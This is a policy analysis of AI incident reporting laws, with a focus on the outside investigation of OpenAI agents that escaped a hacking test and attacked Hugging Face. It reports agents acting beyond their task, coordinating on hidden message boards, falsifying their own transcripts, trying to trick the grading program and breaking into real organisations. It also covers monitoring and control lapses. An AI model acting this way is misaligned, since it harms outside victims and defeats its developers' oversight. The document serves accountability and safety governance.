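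It is harder to know how much less candid companies would be if reviewers received more evidence, because nobody can count the incidents that companies keep quiet about. A legal duty to report only reduces the problem, since a company can file on time and still leave out awkward details. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI developers. A candid report may set out which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time. Those details help others prevent the next incident, but could be just as useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company.

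### Findings that both sides can challenge

A reasonable middle course is for a technical body to keep the artifact and answer the reviewer's questions about it. In the aircraft-parts case, the contracting officer could ask DC3 whether the program exploited a known flaw and, if so, when a fix became available. She could also ask whether the protections the company described would have stopped the program.

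DC3's answer should include the sample's hash, so that everyone knows which file the analysts examined. It should also describe their tests and separate what they saw from what they inferred. The company should get a copy of the answer too. If the company insists that its server was up to date, an expert it appoints could visit DC3 and run the same sample on a copy of the server made from the disk image. The officer could then compare the two results without handling the malware.

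The analysts can establish that the company installed a fix 14 months late, but they shouldn't decide whether it broke its contract. The officer has to judge whether the delay made the company's security inadequate. DC3 would also have to keep the sample until the deadline for challenging the findings had passed.

The Defense Department has used a similar arrangement to assess how much damage a loss of information had done. Under the 2015 guidance, engineers, scientists and intelligence staff could examine a contractor's files, and the contracting officer then received an unclassified summary. The reviewers weren't asked to judge how well the contractor had protected the information, but the same method would work for compliance.

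The main drawback would be the strain on DC3's relationship with contractors. DC3 runs a 24-hour hotline and helps victims analyse malware, and a company may be more guarded with it if its findings could end up in a compliance review. Analysts from another office could do the compliance work, but they would need either access to DC3's laboratory or their own copy of the sample, which someone else would then have to secure.

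### What AI incident laws ask for

Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation.

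Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. That kind excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, and the incident must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The July attack on Hugging Face caused no physical injury, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing that month, thought the attack might meet parts of the definition, because the agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, without expecting an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone, and thought an increased risk of catastrophe would be hardest to show. California officials later said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold,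 according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI.

Even when an incident must be reported, the state laws require hardly more than the date and a brief summary. In California, the developer sends the report to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general can seek penalties for violations. Neither office automatically receives a transcript or access to the model. It would be hard to tell from a summary whether a model had deceived its developer, though the developer's duty to report may depend on that.

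The EU takes almost the opposite approach. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

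This gives the EU a way to access the artifact, but the access goes to the authority that imposes the penalty. The Act allows something close to the middle course. The Commission can appoint independent experts to examine the model, though it doesn't have to, and it must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation of such incidents, or require developers to share the lessons with each other.

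The US federal government began building its own incident reporting process in October 2026. Hoefer recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design the reporting process. His department also buys AI systems, so a developer may wonder whether it could lose a contract by reporting candidly.

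The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Developers can also report near misses. Under the practices, the developer itself preserves evidence, reconstructs what the agents did and looks for the root cause.

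An episode Anthropic disclosed in October shows what such a report might cover. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's testing produced 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

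The agencies exclude cases caused mainly by an attack such as prompt injection, so the episode would not have been a control incident if an outsider had planted instructions telling the model to use the real website. Someone has to read the transcript to tell the difference, and an official who receives only a summary has to trust the developer on whether its model acted on its own.

| Regime | Who receives the report | What they receive | Route for the artifact |
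|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Date and short account | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Date and short account | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A state agency | Date and short account | None |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Details of the incident and possible remedies | The Commission can demand access to the model |
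| US federal process | Federal officials, through a process still in design; NIST, the NSA and CISA for voluntary sharing | Disclosures of incidents and near misses | None known |

### How GovAI and LawAI would change the laws

GovAI makes seven recommendations:

- Require developers to report near misses.
- Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
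- Make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it.
- Specify what data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
- Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Independent investigations would do the most to help the people judging compliance learn what the evidence contains. An investigator with access to the transcripts could tell a regulator whether a model had deceived its developer, without the regulator having to read working exploit code.

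Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on how much the government or the public would learn from an incident. For example, developers should have to report the theft of a model even if nobody has been hurt. They suggest that developers send a simple notice while still dealing with the incident and a fuller report afterwards. Agencies should have the power to write more detailed reporting rules and to investigate when a report leaves important questions open.

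Their questions about the Hugging Face attack show why a summary may not be enough. They ask how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, which it could answer with two dates. But they also ask what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how hard it was to escape from the test environment. To check OpenAI's answers to these questions, an investigator would need the original instructions, the transcripts and details of the test system.

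Arnold and Llerena also worry about evidence reaching too few people. Some state laws restrict what officials can pass on about models that developers use internally, so a state agency might be unable to share a national security warning with federal experts who would understand it. They want governments to share such information with capable agencies and close allies under clear confidentiality rules. To avoid punishing companies for finding problems, they suggest that laws could let developers combine their reports and remove company names. Combined, anonymous reports would work for statistics on common failures, but an investigator can't examine a model without knowing whose it is.

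A safe harbour may therefore be more useful for serious incidents, and lawmakers would have to decide how far it extends. They could copy the defence clause, under which a report alone isn't proof of poor security but can count alongside other evidence. Or they could follow CIRCIA and stop regulators from using the report at all, but let them gather the same facts elsewhere. For AI incidents, the CIRCIA model would work only if regulators or independent investigators had the power to obtain transcripts and access to the model. Otherwise, the developer's protected report might be the only evidence they had.

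## What on-site access let investigators find: the Hugging Face case

OpenAI voluntarily let three outside researchers examine evidence from the July attack on Hugging Face, but only in its offices. The evidence included attack code, stolen credentials and the private reasoning of an unreleased model, so OpenAI had good reasons not to send it to anyone. The investigation is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn when dangerous evidence stays on site.

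### What METR asked for and what it got

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating AI agents that act against human intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents had done, how their reasoning developed, whether they had deceived people and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wanted investigators to look for the root cause, for example by checking whether a particular round of training had rewarded similar behaviour, and to ask whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

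This would require enough access for investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

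OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation the next day. Wijk and colleagues list seven questions they could try to answer. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, and collaboration between agents. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the hacking test, ExploitGym, had contributed to the misbehaviour.

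The agreement did not cover whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The question about a broader pattern was reasonable, since METR had published a report that May documenting 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions.

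| METR's July proposal | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
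| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under a contract with METR. Their first visit ran from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, and OpenAI then invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August. According to a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, they could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices and stayed until ten each night.

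METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis and valued that use at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but it agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the work.

### Reading the evidence on OpenAI's computers

The agents had improvised their message board on the Artifactory server. To post a message, an agent created a folder in the server's temporary storage and used the message as the folder's name. Other agents could then read it by listing the folders.

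On 20 July OpenAI copied about 20 million files and folders from that storage. About 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", probably because the agents' usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put these first. Most were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. By joining the fragments, the team identified roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. Including others it couldn't classify with confidence, the team put the total at over 70,000.

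The team worked directly with only the 1.2 million "zz" entries. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the other 18.8 million, which didn't look like deliberate messages, though most seemed related to cheating on hacking tasks.

Their other main source was the agents' transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning verbatim. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes). Three people couldn't read that much in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, and that work was often unreliable.

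OpenAI therefore also controlled how fast the team could read. It let them process 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. OpenAI redacted details of the transcripts' length, but suppose the average was 10 million tokens:

- 1,300 transcripts × 10 million tokens = 13 billion tokens
- 13 billion ÷ 40 million a minute = 325 minutes, or about 5.4 hours, for one search of the whole set
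- 12 searches × 5.4 hours = 65 hours.

The team ran 12 searches of the full set for different kinds of behaviour. These searches alone would have taken more than the third visit's two days at the first visit's speed, but six and a half hours at 400 million tokens a minute.

### How the findings changed with each visit

The team received large datasets on the first and third visits and spent the second mainly analysing what they already had. They substantially rewrote their report after each return.

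| Visit | Evidence available | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; about 150,000 message-board entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Little with confidence, because they didn't know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | More about the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
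| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | How the agents' large joint projects developed, and who wrote and read many of the messages |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or the flaws the agents used. To test whether this search had found most of the relevant agents, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team found the writers of only three of those.

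Three out of 15 is 20%, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly have been from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six of the 15 to their writers. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of those. Allowing for some that the search had missed, it estimated that the investigators had been working with roughly 30% of the attack.

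On 3 August, the investigators had already asked OpenAI for broader data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take much longer. In its next draft, on 7 August, the team warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. Five days later, OpenAI sent the results of its own test and invited the team back to examine a fuller set. Without the test, the team might have published much more confident conclusions based on the same incomplete evidence.

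For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board, which gave 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The team repeated the test on 100 messages. They found the exact action that posted 93 of them and believed that agents in the set had written another six. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of messages written by these agents was probably at least about 95%. The test couldn't detect an agent that joined the attack without posting on the board.

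The fuller evidence changed several conclusions. The team had thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, meant a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was part of an agent's name. That agent had assigned work to hundreds of others and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In the New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, Cotra said that the team learned about the agents' complex organisation only on their last day.

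The size of the attack also became clearer. Each transcript covers one agent's run, so the first 285 could not have supported the final count of about 700 attackers. Investigators found on the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

Greenblatt wrote that the team's view of the agents' aims also "shifted greatly" on the last visit, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). In July OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that marked their work operated, so that they could trick it. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible.

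This conclusion depends partly on an AI model's classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the marking program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It rated the marking program as the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. The team had no time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap. The difference still matters for prevention, because a developer who believed that the agents wanted the answers might just hide the answers better, which would leave agents that wanted to fool the marking program with a reason to break in.

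The short visits left gaps that more time might have filled. The team discovered one of the agents' experiments on the marking program too late to find out how it ended. They ran searches for joint projects and team structures but didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis. In their description of methods, they also say they "no longer recall" some searches from the first visit.

Having access to the logs only at OpenAI's offices made this harder. OpenAI sent the team their unfinished draft and some supporting material on 1 August, so they could write elsewhere, but they couldn't check the logs between visits. They added one anecdote after leaving and couldn't confirm whether the agent had carried out the risky experiment it was considering.

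### What the investigators couldn't examine

The most important missing evidence was the internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team could read what the model's agents had written during the attack, but couldn't test whether the agents would behave differently in other circumstances.

A researcher told the team that training had taught agents to collaborate with each other in some situations. This could explain why so many of them followed instructions from strangers on a message board. One test would be to run the model again with messages that didn't look like instructions, and another would be to compare it with a version that hadn't received that training. But the team couldn't run the model, and the agreement excluded questions about training.

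The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. They could request more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times, but they had to know what to ask for, and sometimes the data wasn't available in time. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct within the time and computing power available.

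The team worked out approximate times themselves from moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance by running a command that displays the date. They then estimated the times of the actions in between. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and tried to predict each from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also retrieved 20 exact times for a separate check.

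The agreed dates excluded other parts of the incident. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. It said it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. The team's evidence supported the end date, but the agreement didn't allow them to check the start date.

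Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. After 13 July they compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators couldn't examine either episode. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job.

The limits on the investigators' questions may have mattered as much as the limits on dates. Jackson and Ford describe three chances OpenAI had to notice the agents' activity before the Hugging Face attack. One team saw an agent using a message board in late May, another found related evidence on 27 June, and an outage on the message board set off a security incident on 5 July. The last two fall within the agreed dates, but the investigators couldn't assess why OpenAI failed to stop the agents, because their questions were limited to the agents and the test.

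### What readers of the public report can check

The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, putting curly brackets around each paraphrase and angle brackets around any part they weren't sure they had understood.

An agent's original words are important for judging what it intended. One agent recognised that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Readers can judge that quotation for themselves, whereas a paraphrase would require them to trust that the investigators had understood the agent, whose notes were often cryptic. The team left out one excerpt, about whether a falsified record would fool the marking program, because it wasn't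 among the thirty chosen and they weren't confident enough to paraphrase it.

OpenAI also removed details of how it trained and used the internal research model and how often the agents' isolated environments reset. These cuts make some of the investigators' estimates impossible to check. The investigators first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the board, then lowered this to 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change.

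The investigators state at the top of the report that, apart from the cuts they mark, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This assurance is useful because they had seen the text before OpenAI cut it. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to agree on how to describe the removal, the investigators could have used this statement to warn readers.

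But the statement covers only what was important to the investigators' conclusions. OpenAI could have cut a fact important to a regulator, such as the date a manager first heard about the message board, without making the statement false. The statement also doesn't cover evidence the investigators never saw.

These terms are still better than the ones METR had accepted a year earlier. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b under a nondisclosure agreement that required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI had a right to redact, but they don't mention a right to approve the report. OpenAI did comment on more than confidential information, and the team edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

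### How independent was the investigation?

Some of the criticism came from close to the investigation. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist. He told the New York Times, whose report The Indian Express reprinted, that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

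Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, disputes that commercial secrecy justifies such limits. She noted that the nuclear and aviation industries also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders can examine their systems. In an interview for PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026), she called the story of machines going rogue a distraction from the real problem. The agreed questions were open to a similar objection, because they dealt far more with the agents' behaviour than with the company's.

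Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". In comments quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident's technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside specialists such as METR.

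OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers into its offices and supported publication of their report. The spokesperson called the work an important precedent and said OpenAI would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. The spokesperson did not explain in this reply why the investigators couldn't examine the later attack on OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues also call the exercise an excellent precedent, and they praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data while the company's own investigation was still under way. Cotra nevertheless agrees with the critics that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

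The investigators also disclosed in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that these pressures affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

It is hard to know how much difference this made. The report includes frank criticism of the agents, which falsified records and pressed each other to take risks. But OpenAI can accept harsh findings about the agents more easily than about its managers, and the agreement kept the team away from most questions that could have led to harsh findings about managers. The report therefore can't show whether METR would have softened serious criticism of the company.

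The free use of OpenAI's models, worth $400,000, probably influenced METR less than its need for access did. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so the free use was worth less than 1% of that. It could pay for its own computing, but it can't buy another company's transcripts. It also has to consider its next case, and by October it was investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

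METR's finances at least compare well with one alternative. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

### Which limits did the evidence require?

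The rule that the logs stay in OpenAI's offices was justified on security grounds. A copy would have given its recipient records of working attacks, and a leak could have exposed stolen credentials that someone had forgotten to replace. The rule slowed the work and prevented some later checks, but more visits would have solved much of that.

OpenAI also had a good reason to lock up the internal research model, which had done most of the hacking. A complete ban on running it is harder to justify. OpenAI could have kept the weights and run a few of the investigators' experiments in an environment with no outside connection. Its agents had just escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, so the time needed to build a safer one could justify a delay of weeks or months, but not a permanent ban.

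Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure could have exposed customers' data and unrelated secrets, but a supervised search would have reduced that risk. The investigators had already worked with an OpenAI researcher to check the 18.8 million other entries from the message-board storage, and OpenAI could have offered similar help with other systems.

OpenAI says the limit of thirty excerpts protected commercial secrets. A competitor might learn something about OpenAI's training methods from the agents' original words. That is a reason to keep the excerpts out of a public report, but not to keep them from an official who has a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI already has the private version with more than 100 excerpts and could let an official read it in the same offices.

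The dates and questions are the clearest examples of OpenAI's control over the terms. OpenAI described the later compromise of its own systems at Black Hat, a security conference, and in its August report, so it can't have considered the whole subject secret. Its staff were busy and a narrower investigation could finish sooner, but these are reasons to investigate the later compromise separately, not reasons to let OpenAI decide whether anyone investigates it.

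OpenAI chose the investigators and limited them to six days, but neither was necessary to keep the dangerous evidence secure. A public body could have chosen a larger team, set its own dates and questions, and had the team read the transcripts on OpenAI's computers under the same security rules.

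## Are outside assessors secure enough to hold sensitive artifacts?

Giving an assessor a copy of a dangerous artifact creates a second place to steal it from, but the added risk may be small if the assessor guards the copy well. Several assessors had security failures in 2026, and accounts of those failures give some idea of how well assessors guard such copies.

### METR's stolen key

METR (2026) reported in February that its staff needed a login method that resists phishing and, for most services, an approved device. It said its computers ran only approved software and an automated system monitored for signs of a break-in. It also reported having a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an outside auditor checks the design of an organisation's controls as of a particular date.

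The next month, an attacker broke into a computer outside those defences. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that one of its researchers had been running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login, but the app, largely written by AI, had a flaw that switched off the login check without warning. For several days, anyone could use the app.

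The server held an API key, a password that lets a program use a company's models and charges the use to an account. METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of new websites for hastily built AI projects with keys to steal. The attacker got METR's key by asking an agent for it, then installed a separate login to come back. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits on publicly available models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that the developer had supplied the credits free, so METR didn't lose that money.

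That averages about $28,600 a day. Spending on that scale was easier to miss at METR because its tests are so large that heavy use and strange error messages were normal. The credits were free, so spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time METR could not set a limit on this kind of key.

After tracing the problem, METR cut off the researcher's access and replaced every credential on the server. It copied the server's disk and the researcher's laptop as evidence before wiping the laptop. METR says the attacker compromised nothing beyond the one key, and its security consultant, Calif, confirmed its findings. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data.

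### The database that held the wrong transcripts

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to the most advanced AI models. They tried passwords stolen elsewhere, sent staff deceptive messages and scanned new services as METR put them online, with AI agents doing much of the searching.

Around the same time, METR's public website for viewing transcripts had a bug in its database queries. Queries normally returned only published material, but anyone who found the bug could also read unpublished test results. The database should have contained nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward.

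The attackers had tried this entry point in passing. METR says there is no indication that they found the bug or read any unpublished data. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to exploit the bug, work out which transcripts mattered and download them without triggering any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely. METR had shut the service down after the tip, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. Luckily, the attackers never came back to it.

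Outsiders can't check these conclusions. METR reached them with consultants it hired. It showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. It has since expanded its logging of database queries, so its records from May might have been incomplete.

### Four classes of data

METR sorts what it holds into four classes. The published version is simplified, but an assessor could use it to decide who may hold what:

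| Class | What it includes | How METR handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Released transcripts and results | Open to the public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models; keys to those models | Few obstacles for researchers |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models; models' hidden reasoning; keys to either, or to models without their usual safeguards | Behind information barriers |
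| Highly sensitive information | How developers build and train models; release dates; developers' internal incidents | Behind information barriers |

Suppose a developer asks METR to investigate why one of its public models misbehaved. A transcript of the model's visible answers would count as generic, so any METR researcher could help read it. If the transcript includes the model's hidden reasoning, it is sensitive, and only the people working on that case should see it. A key that runs the model with its safeguard classifiers off is also sensitive, even though the model is public. The developer's account of how its managers handled the incident belongs in the highest class.

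The scheme puts a key in the same class as the material it unlocks. In March, this limited the damage, because the key on the researcher's server opened only public models. In May, the classes gave no protection, because somebody had put sensitive transcripts in a database meant for generic ones.

METR's classes mostly reflect how secret the material is. For hazardous artifacts, an assessor should also consider how much harm the material could do. A transcript from a public model would be classed as generic based on the model alone, but if it contains a working exploit for an unfixed flaw, it needs at least as much protection as a private model's answers to harmless questions.

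### When a test reaches the real internet

An assessor that keeps its client's secrets safe can also let the client's model harm someone else. Irregular builds simulated networks for AI models to attack, so that developers can measure the models' hacking ability. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models reached the internet during tests with Irregular and broke into three real organisations.

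Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models had internet access, although Anthropic had told them they did not. In four of the runs, the fictional company that Irregular had chosen as a target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real website and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

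The first incidents happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until Anthropic's review in late July. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed either. Models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company has no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems or a leak of their data. It says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but The Record noted that Irregular hadn't disclosed the total number. The incidents were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks anyway, and the models usually strayed late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

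The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem, which OpenAI (2026) described on 4 August. AISI had given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but hadn't told them exactly how they could use it. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

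AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The incidents at Irregular went unnoticed for up to three months. The two tests differed in other ways, but live monitoring probably explains much of the difference in detection time.

### What OpenAI changed in August

In the same post, OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review would cover which tests carry the most risk, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, and how testers should isolate models and protect credentials. It would also cover what should make a tester stop and how quickly testers should report an incident. AISI had told OpenAI about its incident six days after detecting it.

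This was a list of subjects for review and contained no finished rules. In September, OpenAI published broader principles for outside assessments. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists them, including an agreed scope and access proportionate to legal, security and intellectual-property limits. An assessor would still need to know, for example, whom to call outside working hours if a model starts scanning other people's computers.

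Anthropic said it would make the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and would check its testing suppliers more rigorously. That seems right, since the developer supplies the dangerous model and usually knows the most about what it can do.

Other suppliers have caused leaks too. Hurel and colleagues cite a contractor that left a folder open to anyone in 2025, revealing which websites it used to refine Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that anyone misused the folder. In August 2025, thieves did more damage by stealing access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. They used the tokens to copy large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys.

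### The fear that secrets will reach rivals

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI also feared evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. Measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators work and preventing evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

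A ban on working at two developers would be manageable if it applied to individuals, because an assessment organisation could send different people to each. If it applied to whole organisations, METR might have to choose between studying OpenAI's models and investigating Anthropic's incidents. That would matter because there are few experienced assessors. It is also awkward for an assessor to ask somebody about an employee's boss while that employee is watching.

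METR tries to limit what its researchers know about each other's work. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab" even when both people in the conversation know which company it is. Only the researchers testing a model can see its answers. Staff also practise deflecting awkward questions, and learn that even confirming METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal information. These habits prevent accidental disclosures, but researchers who change jobs will still remember any training methods they learned about.

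Developers' own employees also change jobs, and they usually know far more than outside assessors do. In 2025, the US Justice Department charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the computers Google uses to train AI.

Tight control of information can also make an investigation worse. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face. The stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, employees who have read about them may be more hesitant to share useful information with an assessor.

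### Is the owner any safer?

In the July attack, the material was held by its owner, not an outside assessor. OpenAI said its models had found and combined flaws across its own research environment. California has since sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has yet tested that claim.

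OpenAI's repairs show how much protection had been missing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had strengthened the isolation around code that models write, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that people or programs keep even when they aren't using it. Its monitoring had previously focused on the work it considered riskiest and left out some runs in which models used tools. Under the new system, staff should pause any activity that triggers a top-level alert if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

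None of this shows whether assessors or developers are safer, because no study compares how often they lose material. Counting the known cases would be misleading because METR chose to publish two near misses that a more secretive organisation might have withheld, and Irregular hasn't given a total. Developers also hold much more material and attract more attackers.

The cases are also weak evidence of how an assessor would hold up against a government's hackers. The March thief seems to have been looking for any exposed key, and the May group appeared to want money. A state that wanted an unreleased model would probably try harder. For now, an assessor may have only a key to such a model, and the developer can cancel a key but not a copy of the weights.

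### Controls that would have helped

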